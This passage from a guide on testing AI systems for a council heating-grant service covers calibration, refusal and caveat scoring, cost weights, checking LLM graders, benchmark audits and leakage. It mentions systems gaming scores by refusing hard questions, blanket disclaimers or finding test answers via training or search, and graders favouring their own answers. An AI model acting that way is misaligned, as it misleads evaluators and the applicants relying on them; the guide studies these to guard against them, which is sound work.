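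Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest overall error, 0.286. When it chose the top confidence level, which the researchers treated as 95%, it was right 68.5% of the time. GPT-4.1 had the highest error, 0.546, and was right 40.6% of the time at that level. Strict marking may explain part of the gap between confidence and accuracy, since a refusal counted as correct only if it gave the expected reason.

Depending on the model, 73% to 99% of responses carried the top confidence level. This lack of variation is a bigger practical problem than the size of the error in stated confidence. A council can correct for a system that reports 95% confidence when it is right 70% of the time, but if nearly every response has the same confidence level, a threshold will accept or reject almost all of them.

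Small models may be even worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a confidence percentage, gave a near-maximum figure more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right.

Calibration also depends on how hard the questions are. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2025 or earlier on six sets of questions. Average confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%, but the models were overconfident on hard tests and often underconfident on easy ones. In one test, they guessed a person's age at death and stated the chance that the guess was within a given number of years. When the margin was one year, they stated 34.2% on average, but the true chance was 9.6%. A system that looks well calibrated on easy questions about opening hours may therefore be overconfident on harder questions about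 denials.

Newer models seem better calibrated on some tests, but release date doesn't reliably predict calibration. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse in *ConfidenceBench* than models from Google's previous generation. Prompts and question types also affect the results, so the council should measure calibration on its own cases.

The tester must also decide how to score refusals. If the tester drops them, a system can improve its Brier score by refusing the hard questions. ffrench-Constant and colleagues instead replaced each refusal with a random choice at 25% confidence. On one set of questions, most refusals occurred because the models would not quote copyrighted books, not because they were unsure. For the heating grant, the tester could score confidence on direct answers and always report coverage beside it.

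### Partial answers, caveats and wrong reasons

Many replies fall between a plain answer and a plain refusal. Suppose Eve asks whether she qualifies and how much the grant pays. R1 to R4 settle the first question but give no amount, so the best reply answers the first part and refuses the second. The tester can score the two parts as separate cases and average the scores. This penalizes a system for one needless refusal if it refuses both parts, and for an unsupported answer if it invents an amount.

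A conditional answer needs its own entry in the scoring guide. If Eve leaves out her savings, "You qualify if your savings are below £6,000" should receive no penalty, because the specification accepts it. If her savings are on file, the same answer leaves her to make a check the system could have made. The penalty might then be 0.5, half that for a needless refusal.

Caveats are easier to abuse. Kirichenko and colleagues count a response with caveats as an abstention, which makes sense if the caveat shows that the model noticed the problem. But suppose System A adds "This may be wrong, so please check with the council" to every reply. A lenient grader would count all 180 of its direct answers as refusals, raising System A's refusal recall from 25% to 100%, even though applicants would still receive the same 70 errors.

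A disclaimer that appears in every reply should earn no credit. The tester can delete it and grade the rest. A caveat should earn credit only if it identifies what prevents a definite answer in that case, such as "Your form does not give your savings". In a matched pair of cases, the caveat should appear only in the reply to the unanswerable one.

Warnings may lead people to check answers, but the council can put the same warning on the page whichever system it buys. If a trial with users shows that the warning prevents harm, the council should lower the penalty for an error for every system.

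A model can also be right to refuse but give the wrong reason. In *RefusalBench*, GPT-4o gave the right reason for only 54.1% of its correct refusals. If the reason must match exactly, a refusal with the wrong reason gets the same mark as an unsupported answer, although it does much less harm. For the heating grant, a wrong reason could carry no penalty if the next step is still right, and a penalty of 1 if it sends the applicant to the wrong place. If 20 of B's 74 correct refusals did that, B's average penalty would rise from 0.66 to 0.76. But a false statement about the rules in a refusal should carry the same penalty as any other error.

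### Who sets the costs

The supplier shouldn't set the scoring penalties for wrong answers and needless refusals, because it can choose figures that favour its product. The grants office also has a conflict of interest, because needless refusals send its staff extra referrals, while applicants bear most of the harm from wrong answers. Caseworkers and a local advice charity could propose the figures, and elected councillors could approve them before anyone sees the results.

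People find it hard to put a number on harm, but they can say how many needless referrals they would accept to prevent one wrong answer. If they say ten, a wrong answer counts as ten times as bad as a needless referral.

The council may want different confidence thresholds for yes and no answers. Wrongly telling someone she qualifies wastes an application, but wrongly telling her she doesn't may leave her without heating money. If those errors carry penalties of 5 and 20, and a refusal carries a penalty of 1, Chow's rule gives thresholds of 0.8 for a yes and 0.95 for a no.

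The threshold also depends on how long people wait after a refusal. If a caseworker replies within minutes and the penalty for a refusal is 0.2, the threshold rises from 0.9 to 0.98. If the wait is three weeks and the penalty is 4, the threshold falls to 0.6. Hiring another caseworker can therefore change how often the system should answer.

### Reporting a range of costs

Reasonable people will still disagree about the figures, so the tester should show how far the ranking depends on them. These are the average costs when 95% of cases are answerable and a needless refusal costs 1:

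| Cost of an error | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 1.17 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 2.33 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 5.83 | 2.02 | 0.95 |

System A has the lowest total penalty if an error is less than about 3 times as bad as a needless refusal, B if it is between about 3 and 20 times as bad, and C if it is worse than that. Councillors who disagree about whether an error is 5 or 15 times as bad can still agree on B. If they think it is 50 times as bad, none of these systems should answer the public unless the council can filter out more of the errors, for example with a confidence threshold.

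If the tester also publishes the five outcome counts for each topic, an advice charity can weight the outcomes by its own view of how good or bad each one is and see whether it would choose a different system.

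## Choosing and checking the grader

A grader has to mark each response against its reference answer before a tester can count errors and refusals. The grader can be a program, a language model or a person, and a test of written rules usually needs all three.

### Dividing up the marking

| Part of the response | Grader | Example from the heating grant |
|---|---|---|
| Decision, amount, date or rule number | Program | The reply to Ada gives "does not qualify" and cites R1 and R2 |
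| Whether the text makes a particular point | Model with a rubric | The letter tells Ada that her savings are over the limit |
| Whether an argument about the rules is sound | Expert | A briefing for the officer sets out fairly why an emergency might count as exceptional under R4 |

A grading program is cheap to run and consistent, but the answer must be in a predictable place. The tester can have the system fill in a short form with its decision, rules and figures, as well as write the letter. The letter still needs grading, because it may not match the form.

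Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, show which answers can be marked this way. They had language models extract facts from 101 appeals over Polish public contracts, such as the filing date and the fee paid, and compared the results with values a researcher had verified. GPT-4.1 averaged 98.6% accuracy on yes-or-no facts and 98.1% on dates, amounts and counts. Names were harder to mark because a slightly different version of an organisation's name counted as an error. The researchers therefore compared only the number of organisations that had joined each side, so a model that listed the wrong organisations would still be marked correct if the number matched.

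### What the grader's question measures

Small changes to the question a model grader receives can reverse its verdict. Suppose Ada's letter correctly states her income and the R1 limit but doesn't mention her savings.

| Question | Correct verdict |
|---|---|
| Do the rules and her file support every claim? | Yes |
| Does the letter give every rule that makes her ineligible? | No |
| Is this a good letter? | Depends on the grader's taste |

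Arunkumar's graders also did much better when the question was about the outcome of a change than about the truth of the reasons.

Each criterion in a rubric should cover one thing and include the correct figure, as in "States that savings must be below £6,000". One note in Vals AI's Missouri sample calls for the exact time limit, the conditions, and whether the state takes benefits offline first. If this note also serves as a grading criterion, as it may, two graders could reasonably disagree about how to score a response that covers only two of the three.

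### How Public Benefits Bench chose its grader

Vals AI had four candidate graders and a group of SNAP experts mark the same 20 GPT-5.5 responses on 124 criteria. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the experts most often, so Vals AI used it to grade the whole benchmark.

| | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Grok 4.3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True passes | 67 | 66 | 66 | 64 |
| True fails | 33 | 33 | 32 | 34 |
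| False fails | 15 | 16 | 16 | 18 |
| False passes | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Published agreement | 80.6% | 79.8% | 79.0% | 79.0% |

A false fail is a criterion that the experts passed and the candidate failed, and a false pass is the reverse. Two criteria separate the best candidate from the worst, which is far too few to show that Claude Opus 4.7 is the better grader. A grader that passed every criterion would have agreed with the experts on 82 of them.

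Each candidate's four counts add up to 122, not 124, perhaps because the experts gave no verdict on two criteria. Leaving those out would raise Claude Opus 4.7's agreement from 100/124 to 100/122, or 82.0%. The labels still look right. True passes plus false fails equal everything the experts passed, so their total should be the same for every candidate, and it is 82 for all four candidates. If someone had swapped the labels for false fails and false passes, the totals would range from 70 to 74.

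### Correcting a score for the grader's errors

The table gives two rates for Claude Opus 4.7:

- sensitivity = share of met criteria that the grader passes = 67/82 = 0.82
- specificity = share of unmet criteria that the grader fails = 33/40 = 0.83

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend using these rates to correct the raw score. Their formula comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on screening tests:

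- corrected score = (observed score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Claude Opus 5 leads the benchmark with 76.9%. Its corrected score is (0.769 + 0.825 − 1) / (0.817 + 0.825 − 1), or about 93%.

The correction is so large because the grader fails many criteria that the model met. If the model met 926 of 1,000 criteria, the grader would pass about 757 of those and wrongly pass 13 of the other 74, for a total of 770. A perfect model would score 82% with this grader. The grader's errors raise the scores of weak models, so correcting for them would lower the score of the lowest-ranked model, Laguna XS.2, from 41.4% to 37%. If the error rates are the same for every model, the correction leaves the ranking unchanged but makes each gap between scores about 1.6 times as wide.

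### Why the corrected score is unreliable too

The corrected 93% is based on very few expert marks. Lee and colleagues also give a formula for a confidence interval that allows for chance in both the test and the expert-marked sample. With about 1,470 criteria in the published test, the 95% interval for Claude Opus 5 runs from about 81% to 100%. More than 90% of that uncertainty comes from the 82 criteria that the experts passed, so adding test questions would hardly narrow the interval.

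Even this interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the 122 marks as independent when they come from only 20 responses. A grader that misreads one long response may get several criteria wrong. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the same correction on reviews of 82 scientific papers, and allows for clustering by repeatedly drawing whole papers at random. Vals AI could draw whole responses from its 20 in the same way.

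The sample contains only GPT-5.5's responses, and the grader's error rates may also differ between models. If specificity stays at 0.83, Claude Opus 5's corrected score is 77% when the grader passes 95% of the criteria the model meets, and 100% when it passes only 77% of them.

Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works on a different mix of responses if the grader's errors depend only on whether a response is right. Otherwise it can fail badly, as Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. He compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. But with Mistral Large as the grader, Gemma's raw score was 12.7 points lower than Qwen's, and the gap grew to 33.0 points when he corrected both models' scores with the same error rates.

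The grader could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0 for a grader that guesses and 1 for a perfect one, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Estimating sensitivity and specificity separately for each model removed the confident but wrong result, but the interval for the difference between the models then ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points.

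Another method, PPI++, starts from the experts' marks on a sample of each model's own answers and uses the grader's marks to refine the estimate. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, three times the true gap. Vals AI's grader, Claude Opus 4.7, has a sensitivity + specificity − 1 of 0.64 on GPT-5.5's responses, which is much better than Mistral Large's result here. Vals AI's experts would have to mark some of Claude Opus 5's responses to find out whether the grader does as well on those.

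Correction can't fix the results of a grader that finds no defects, because the formula then gives an error rate of zero or less. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), which covers AI agents that carry out transactions, the grader reported no defects in one batch of conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23.

### A model marks a legal exam

Karp and colleagues also gave three language models the written exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Each model wrote a judgment on a set of facts, and the official exam committee marked it. GPT-4o then marked the same judgments, using criteria from the committee's documents and a list of correct answers.

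| Model | Committee's total (of 100) | GPT-4o's total (of 100) | Committee on legal provisions (of 30) | GPT-4o on legal provisions (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The pass mark was 50, so GPT-4o passed three judgments that the committee failed. It also gave them similar scores, putting Bielik's judgment only five points behind the best even though the committee called it fit for disqualification. The judgments had looked sound at first glance even to the committee, but it then found that the models had cited irrelevant provisions and some that do not exist.

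The wording of the prompt may explain a small part of the gap. In the published results, the committee gave Bielik 0 out of 10 for logic and GPT-4o gave it 9. But the only 10-point criterion in GPT-4o's prompt is whether the final ruling is precise, clear and enforceable. A judgment can meet that standard even if its reasoning is very poor. But the prompt also covered the correct choice and use of legal provisions, so its wording doesn't explain the difference between 0 and 28.

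The study covers only three judgments, and its grader is a model from 2024. Exam secrecy ruled out blind marking, so the committee knew that AI had written the judgments, though its members said this didn't affect their marks. The result is a good reason to distrust broad marking scales, but it is weak evidence of how well newer models apply narrow yes-or-no criteria.

### Graders that favour their own answers

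Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model answered 620 clinical questions from doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote each one. The researchers compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it, so a model would not look biased just because its answers were better.

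All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. They did so with or without a rubric. Telling them which model had written each answer reduced the bias by only 0.09 places.

Graders can favour their own responses even when the criteria are precise. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program can check, such as a ban on commas. When a response failed a criterion, some graders were over 50% more likely to mark the criterion as met if they had written the response themselves. On tests of computer code, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to make this error on its own responses, although it marked 97% of the criteria correctly.

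On a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, the bias shifted scores by up to 10 points, although five of the 12 graders were slightly stricter with their own responses. The bias was worse for criteria that describe a fault. A benefits test needs some of these, such as "Invents a residence rule", so experts should check more of the marks given on them. A majority vote of five graders from different model families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

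Claude models hold the first two places on *Public Benefits Bench*, and a Claude model grades it. They may deserve those places, but the 20 sample responses can't show whether the grader favors Claude models, because none came from one. GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts on 99 criteria and Claude Opus 4.7 on 100, so Vals AI could regrade the top models' responses with GPT-5.5 and see whether the order changes.

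### Graders that favour long answers

Ansari and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which some graders gave long medical answers high scores even when the researchers had paired the answers with unrelated questions. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), however, only three of the five graders preferred padded answers, while GPT-4o was close to neutral and Claude slightly preferred the shorter version. When the longer answer was more complete, all five usually chose it.

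A tester can check a grader for this bias by making two edits to a correct letter to Ada. Adding a paragraph on the history of the grant should not raise the letter's mark, and cutting the sentence about her savings should lower it.

### A procedure for checking the grader

The council can check its grader in five steps:

1. Draw a sample of responses from every system and topic, including some that the grader passed and some that it failed.
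2. Have two experts mark each response separately, without seeing the grader's verdict or the system's name.
3. Report how often the experts agreed with each other, then have them settle their differences.
4. Compare the grader with the settled marks, separately for each type of error.
5. Mark the whole test again with a second grader from another company.

The council has to measure how often the experts agree with each other before it judges the grader, because that shows what to expect of the grader. A grader that matches the experts on 82% of criteria is doing about as well as a person if the experts agree with each other on 84%, but poorly if they agree on 98%. When the experts often disagree about one criterion, the council should rewrite that criterion before blaming the grader.

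Sampling both passes and fails makes it easier to find errors, but the council then has to weight the results. Suppose the grader passes 900 of 1,000 responses, and the experts check 50 of the passes and 50 of the fails. They find 5 bad responses among the passes and 40 among the fails. Without weighting, the grader would seem to have caught 40 of 45 bad responses, or 89%. But at those rates, there are about 90 bad responses among all 900 passes and 80 among the 100 fails, so the grader caught only about 80 of 170, or 47%.

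Based on the same figures, the system's true score works out to 83%, not 90%. If the experts do this for each system, the council doesn't need to assume that the grader makes the same errors on all of them.

An overall figure can also hide a weakness that matters for one system. These results are invented:

| Type of error | Errors the experts found | Errors the grader caught |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong figure or limit | 40 | 38 (95%) |
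| Missing reason for a denial | 40 | 31 (78%) |
| Claim that the rules do not support | 40 | 24 (60%) |
| Wrong next step after a refusal | 40 | 27 (68%) |

This grader catches 75% of the errors overall, but it would give too high a score to a system that tends to invent rules. The council could have experts mark unsupported claims, or improve the part of the grader's prompt that covers them and test it on new responses. If one type of error is rare, the tester can add examples to correct letters, but should report the results for those letters separately because planted errors may be easier to spot.

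The expert-marked sample doesn't have to be huge. Lee and colleagues needed about 200 examples to get an interval narrower than 10 percentage points when the grader had a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 and the observed score was 30%. Clustered marks would require more examples.

Using a second grader shows which conclusions depend on the choice of grader. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) reports three comparisons, each marked by two graders. The first difference was 2.3 points under both graders, the second was 7.0 points under one and 10.7 under the other, and the third was −16.7 and −19.0. The direction never changed, but changing seven of the 600 marks would have erased the smallest difference. If two systems swap places under the second grader, the council should treat them as tied until experts have marked the responses on which the graders disagree.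 The experts should also mark some responses on which the graders agree, since two models can make the same mistake.

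## Auditing the benchmark and keeping it current

A grader can agree with the experts on nearly every response and still give wrong marks, because the reference answers may be wrong. Xiao and Cai looked for faults in nine public benchmarks that ask a system to apply written rules to a case. They compared reference answers with the rules, ran the benchmarks' own code, and regraded saved responses from three models. They found defects in the reference answers, the programs that produce them, the scorers, and the information given in the cases.

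### A reference answer that breaks the rule

RuleArena Tax has 300 cases in which a model works out how much US tax a person owes or gets back. On one line of the tax form, the taxpayer must subtract credits from tax and enter zero if the result is zero or less. In one case the tax is $7,102 and the credits are $8,192, so the entry should be zero. The benchmark's program instead used −$1,090 in the rest of the calculation, so its reference answer was a refund of $387, when the person owes $703.

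Restoring the zero changed 27 of the 300 reference answers. When Xiao and Cai regraded the three models' responses, 61 changed from fail to pass and one from pass to fail. In 48 of the 61, the model had explicitly applied the step that the program left out. The correction also cut Claude Haiku 5.5's lead over Gemma 4 31B from 14 cases to four.

### A faulty program with the right answer

DeonticBench supplies each case with a program that works out the answer from the rules and facts. In one tax case, Alice supports her father Bob, and the law allows an exemption of $2,000 for each of them. The program counts Bob twice and leaves Alice out, so it still reaches the correct total of $4,000. When Xiao and Cai removed the duplicate, the exemption fell to $2,000 and the tax rose from $25,055.08 to $25,675.08.

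Screening found discrepancies in 20 of the 618 programs, although the benchmark's scoring rule accepted the output of all 618. These errors don't show that any reference answer is wrong, but they matter if someone reuses the programs to train a model or explain decisions. A council that uses one program both to compute reference answers and to list the reasons for real denials should therefore check the program's steps as well as its results.

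The same thing can happen in a response. In one RuleArena case, Gemma added up five tax credits and got $8,841 instead of $7,841. Both totals exceeded the tax, so the next line was zero and the final answer matched the corrected reference.

### A scorer that misreads amounts

One LegalBench task, taken from a set of tax questions called SARA, is to calculate how much tax a person owes. The scorer is supposed to accept any amount within about 10% of the reference, but it deletes decimal points before reading the number. When the reference is $259,487, it reads an answer of $259,487.13 as 25,948,713 and rejects it. It would accept $2,594.87, a hundredth of the right amount.

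The scorer's second fault is that it rejects every answer when no tax is due. It accepts a whole number *p* against a reference *r* if |*p*/(*r* + 0.1) − 1| < 0.1. When *r* is 0, *p* would have to lie between 0.09 and 0.11, which no whole number does. Four of the 96 test cases have a reference of zero.

Xiao and Cai corrected both faults and regraded the same responses. These are the numbers that passed, beside those for RuleArena Tax:

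| Model | RuleArena Tax, original (of 300) | Corrected | LegalBench SARA, original (of 96) | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 209 | 224 | 8 | 91 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 241 | 261 | 9 | 87 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 195 | 220 | 8 | 88 |

Correcting the LegalBench scorer raised each model's pass rate by more than 80 percentage points and moved GPT-6 Luna from first place to last. LegalBench dates from 2023, and a user publicly reported the scorer's decimal fault in September 2026. The fault may have escaped notice because answers in whole dollars don't trigger it.

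### Identical cases with different answers

PolicyGuardBench tests whether a model can tell if an AI agent broke a policy, given the policy and a summary of what the agent did on a website. Xiao and Cai grouped its 59,997 records by the exact text the model receives and found 279 groups with conflicting answers, covering 780 records. In one pair, the policy bans visits to account pages when risk is high, and the summary lists a click on "REPORTS" and an unknown action. Only one of the two records is labeled a violation.

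When two records have the same text but different answers, a system that always gives the same answer to the same text can't match both. In the newer version of the test set, which has 11,545 records, such a system must get at least 61 wrong, which lowers the best possible score by only about half a percentage point. The larger worry is that the summaries may have left out whatever decided the original answers. If so, many records without a duplicate could have the same gap, and grouping records by identical text would not find them.

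ShARC, which tests whether models ask for missing facts, has a conflict that matters more for refusals. Two of its records describe the same person in Minnesota, who asks whether she qualifies for a programme for Native American students. One reference answer asks about her Native American status, and the other is "No". An annotation explains the "No", but the model never receives it, so asking is the better response.

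### When a wrong step affects the decision

An error in a reference answer can also spread to a later task if the benchmark supplies that answer as a solved step. *OpenExempt* supplies the amounts that each exemption protects from creditors in this way. Its code sometimes counted an exemption once even though the researchers' notes allowed a married couple to claim it twice.

To measure the effect, Xiao and Cai wrote a simpler question for 69 of the cases. In each, a couple files for bankruptcy together under federal exemptions, and the model must find the smallest value of property they can't protect. Each model answered three times, once with the benchmark's amounts, once with corrected amounts and once with no amounts.

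| Model | Benchmark's amounts | Corrected amounts | No amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 50 | 68 | 69 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 66 | 68 | 69 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 65 | 64 | 69 |

In one case, a couple owned a $54,990 car. Two exemptions applied, $8,900 for vehicles and $30,850 for any property, which left $15,240 unprotected. The benchmark had supplied only $4,450 for the vehicle exemption. Haiku used that figure and answered $19,690, but it answered correctly in the other two versions.

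Each model gave only one response per version, so differences of one to three cases mean little. Haiku's 18 extra correct answers are much less likely to be due to chance. All three models did best with no amounts, so even correct amounts gave no measurable help. A council that gives its model a computed list of reasons for each denial takes a similar risk, since the model may repeat an error in the list that it would have avoided by reading the rules.

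### What the audit does not show

A tester can't use the audit to estimate what share of policy benchmarks' answers are wrong, because Xiao and Cai chose benchmarks with accessible code and rules. They checked some parts completely and only a few selected cases in others. The 27 changed answers among 300 RuleArena Tax cases come from correcting one missing step, and the same cases may contain other errors. Language models helped compare answers with the rules, and no legal or tax experts reviewed the findings.

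Some suspected errors were also false alarms. One question asks whether a person can request permission to appeal to a higher tribunal, and the reference answer is an unconditional yes. The audit left that answer unchanged, even though the policy sets deadlines and procedures, because the question asks only whether the person can make the request.

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports that defects were far more common than people assume in two well-known benchmarks that humans had already reviewed. It used language models to search for faults, and having five models audit 50 complex tasks cost under $15. An expert still has to review what the models find, but a council could afford to run such a search before every test.

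### Five checks, in order

The defects suggest a sequence of checks. The tester should start with the reference answers, because the later checks assume that they are right.

1. **Derive each answer by a second route.** A second person or program should start from the written rules without seeing the first answer. RuleArena already contained another program that applied the zero rule correctly, so comparing the two would have exposed the error. Rerunning the original code is no substitute, since *OpenExempt*'s code reproduces its wrong amounts exactly.

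2. **Group identical inputs.** The tester should compare only what the system receives, without hidden notes or labels, and look for groups with different reference answers.

3. **Feed the scorer responses that are deliberately right and wrong.** The reference answers themselves should all pass, and in LegalBench only 92 of 96 did. In TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of office work, an agent must tell three managers what their equipment costs and whether their budget covers it. Replies with the right totals and all three budget judgements reversed got full marks. The tester should also submit a file with responses missing. ConditionalQA's scorer drops unanswered questions from the average, which raised Gemma's score from 47.2% to 58.0% after it failed to return a valid answer to 53 of 285 questions.

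4. **Delete each passage that the answer needs.** If a person can still answer the case from what is left, the passage was unnecessary or its content appears elsewhere. If the tester can't find the passage in the first place, the case has no support for its answer. One LegalBench question asks whether Alice owes $24,056 under a section of tax law, but the supplied extract stops just before the tax rates.

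5. **Rescore saved outputs after every correction.** The tester should report how many responses gained and lost a pass, and whether any systems changed places.

### Two checks on the heating grant

For the second route, a caseworker could answer the 18 heating grant cases from the written rules without seeing the code. Suppose her answers differ from the program's for three people who applied on 31 March 2026 with savings of £5,000, £5,001 and £5,999. The program rejects them under the old £5,000 limit. The caseworker approves them because the council would decide their applications in April, when the limit was £6,000.

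R2 gives the limit as £5,000 "before 1 April 2026" but doesn't specify whether the date of the application or of the decision counts. The program has always used the application date. Both readings are defensible, so the council has to choose one and state it in R2. The rules in RuleArena's airline cases similarly don't specify which bags get the free allowance, so one passenger's total could be $1,019 or $949.

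Suppose the scorer passes any response that contains the word "qualifies". One case for checking it is an eligible applicant who applies on 1 April 2026 with an income of £18,000, savings of £5,999 and 14 months' residence.

| Response | Should it pass? | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|
| "She qualifies." | Yes | Yes |
| "Yes, she can get the grant." | Yes | No |
| "She qualifies only if her savings are below £5,000." | No | Yes |
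| "I cannot tell whether she qualifies." | No | Yes |
| No response | No | No |

The scorer gets three of the five responses wrong, and two of those errors favour the system. Asking the system to enter its decision in a separate field should fix all three, but the tester needs to confirm this by running the same five responses through the new scorer.

### Dated rules and cases that expire

A correct reference answer can become wrong when the rules change. For example, the answer to "I have £5,500 in savings. Am I under the limit?" changed from no to yes on 1 April 2026, when the limit rose. A case that gives the application date keeps its answer, provided that the council settles which date counts and the rule corpus keeps the old limit. The tester should therefore put dates in the cases wherever possible and give undated cases an expiry date.

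Each case should also list the rules its answer depends on. If the council raises the savings limit to £6,500 on 1 April 2027, the tester can then find every case that depends on R2 and work out its answer again. For new applicants, savings of £6,000 change from too high to acceptable. Savings of £5,999 are still acceptable but no longer just below the limit, so the tester needs new cases at £6,499 and £6,500. The old cases remain useful for questions about past decisions.

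Vals AI's Missouri sample shows why the reference answer needs a date too. The tested model cited a November 2025 memo in which the US Department of Agriculture urged states to remove food benefits nine months after issue, even from cards in regular use. Louisiana's switch to this rule took effect in June 2026. The case notes give the nine-month rule as Missouri's but not the date it took effect there, so a later reviewer can't tell whether it was in force when the model answered.

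Graders can be out of date as well. A project's working note, *Claude Code Task*, describes three model graders that marked down responses for citing US census data released in January 2026. The graders treated the data as fabricated because it came out after their training, so the better-informed responses scored lower than the others. This is one informal account, but testers can easily guard against the problem by giving the grader the test date and the current rule.

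### Version numbers

Each change to the rules, cases or scorer should produce a new version number and a note of what changed. The note should also state whether old results still count. Xiao and Cai sort their own corrections this way, and their categories fit the heating grant:

| Change | Example | What to do with old responses |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a reference answer or the scorer | The scorer now reads the decision field | Regrade them |
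| Change anything that the system receives | R2 now specifies the application date | Discard them and run every system again |
| Remove a case that has no defensible answer | Two officers can't agree whether a case belongs in the test | Regrade without it, and report the number of cases before and after |

The council should never change a rule just to fit a reference answer. Something like this happened in SOP-Bench, which tests whether agents follow companies' procedures. A user reported nine answers that contradicted the written rule for handling referral abuse, and two cases in which the rule gave a tie. The maintainers rewrote the rule and kept the answers, so all 200 answers now match the rule. They called this a clarification, but an agent that had correctly followed the old rule would fail under the new one.

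### Why a benchmark was "saturated" at 71.7%

Vals AI has archived version 1 of *Public Benefits Bench* with a notice that performance "has saturated". The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 71.7%. On the same page, Vals AI concludes that no general-purpose model is good enough to trust with SNAP guidance.

These claims are hard to reconcile. The EvalEval Coalition (2026), a group that studies evaluation methods, calls a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest achievable. Version 1 meets neither condition. Claude Fable 5 led the next model, Claude Opus 4.8, by 9.6 points, probably too large a gap to be chance. The grader's errors lower the highest achievable score only to about 82% on the experts' sample.

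Vals AI has not published a specific reason, but the most likely explanation is that it replaced version 1 with version 1.1 and put its standard notice on the old page. The same notice appears on its *CaseLaw* (2026), a test about Canadian court cases with a top score of 79.3%. In any case, a council should not read the notice as evidence that models have mastered SNAP.

The new version raises a more serious problem. Both versions have the same number of questions and criteria, the same grader and simulated client, and the same number of test questions on each topic. Yet the scores differ widely. These are averages for the 12 models that appear in both studies, calculated from the published scores:

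| | Version 1 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One reply | 41.1% | 28.2% |
| One reply, with web search | 48.0% | 32.7% |
| Conversation | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| Conversation, with web search | 55.0% | 58.4% |

The 24.5-point gain from conversation comes from version 1.1. In version 1 the gain was less than eight points, about the same as the gain from web search. Vals AI doesn't explain the difference. It attributes the new figures to the study it first published on 9 June 2026, but the archived page with that date has the old figures. The models also made different numbers of web searches in the two versions, so Vals AI must have run them again instead of only regrading their responses. Until it publishes what changed, there is no good reason to prefer either estimate.

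Claude Fable 5's lead over Claude Opus 4.8 also shrank from 9.6 points to 2.3 in the new version. A council that revises its own test can avoid such confusion by running at least one old system on both versions and publishing both scores together.

### Leakage

A benchmark also goes out of date when its answers reach the systems it tests. Vals AI keeps its test questions private for this reason (*About Vals*). Its *Updates* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 ranked in the top ten on five of nine public benchmarks but on none of the company's private ones. Training on public questions could produce that pattern, but so could a difference in subject, since the private tests lean towards law, tax and finance.

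Comparing a model's results on old and new questions of the same kind gives better evidence of whether it was trained on the test. Vals AI tested models on the 2024 and 2025 exams of the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. The results were consistent, which Vals AI took as a sign that developers were not training on the exams.

The council can do the same with its private cases by writing a fresh set before each test. Suppose a system scores 90% on the old cases and 78% on the new ones. The new cases may be harder, so the council should also test a system whose supplier has never had access to the old cases. If that system scores 80% on both sets, earlier exposure to the old cases probably raised the first system's score on them.

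A model that can search the web can find a benchmark's answers during the test, even if it never saw them in training. Vals AI published the Missouri question on a public page, along with notes that contain its answer. If the question is still in the test, a model could find that page while it is being scored. Once a case has appeared in a report, a demonstration or a supplier's meeting, the tester should therefore remove it from the private set. The tester should also check the system's search history for pages about the benchmark.

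## Deciding from the results whether a system may be used

An audited benchmark and a checked grader give the council an error rate for each kind of mistake. The council still has to decide which rates it can accept, and it should do so before the test, when it decides how serious each kind of mistake is.

### Limits for each type of harm

A system can have the lowest average cost and still make one serious mistake too often. The council therefore needs a separate limit for each type of harm as well as the cost weights. For the heating grant, the limits might look like this:

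| Error | Cases that count | Limit | Cases needed with no errors | Cases needed with one error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives an unsupported answer | Unanswerable cases | 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Tells an eligible person that she does not qualify | Eligible applicants | 2% | 149 | 236 |
| Tells an ineligible person that he qualifies | Ineligible applicants | 5% | 59 | 93 |

The last two columns show how many cases the council must test to be 95% confident that the true rate is below the limit. The limit for needless refusals can be looser. If the council accepts a rate of up to 20%, a system passes if it refuses 13 or fewer of 100 answerable cases.

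### What a test with no errors can show

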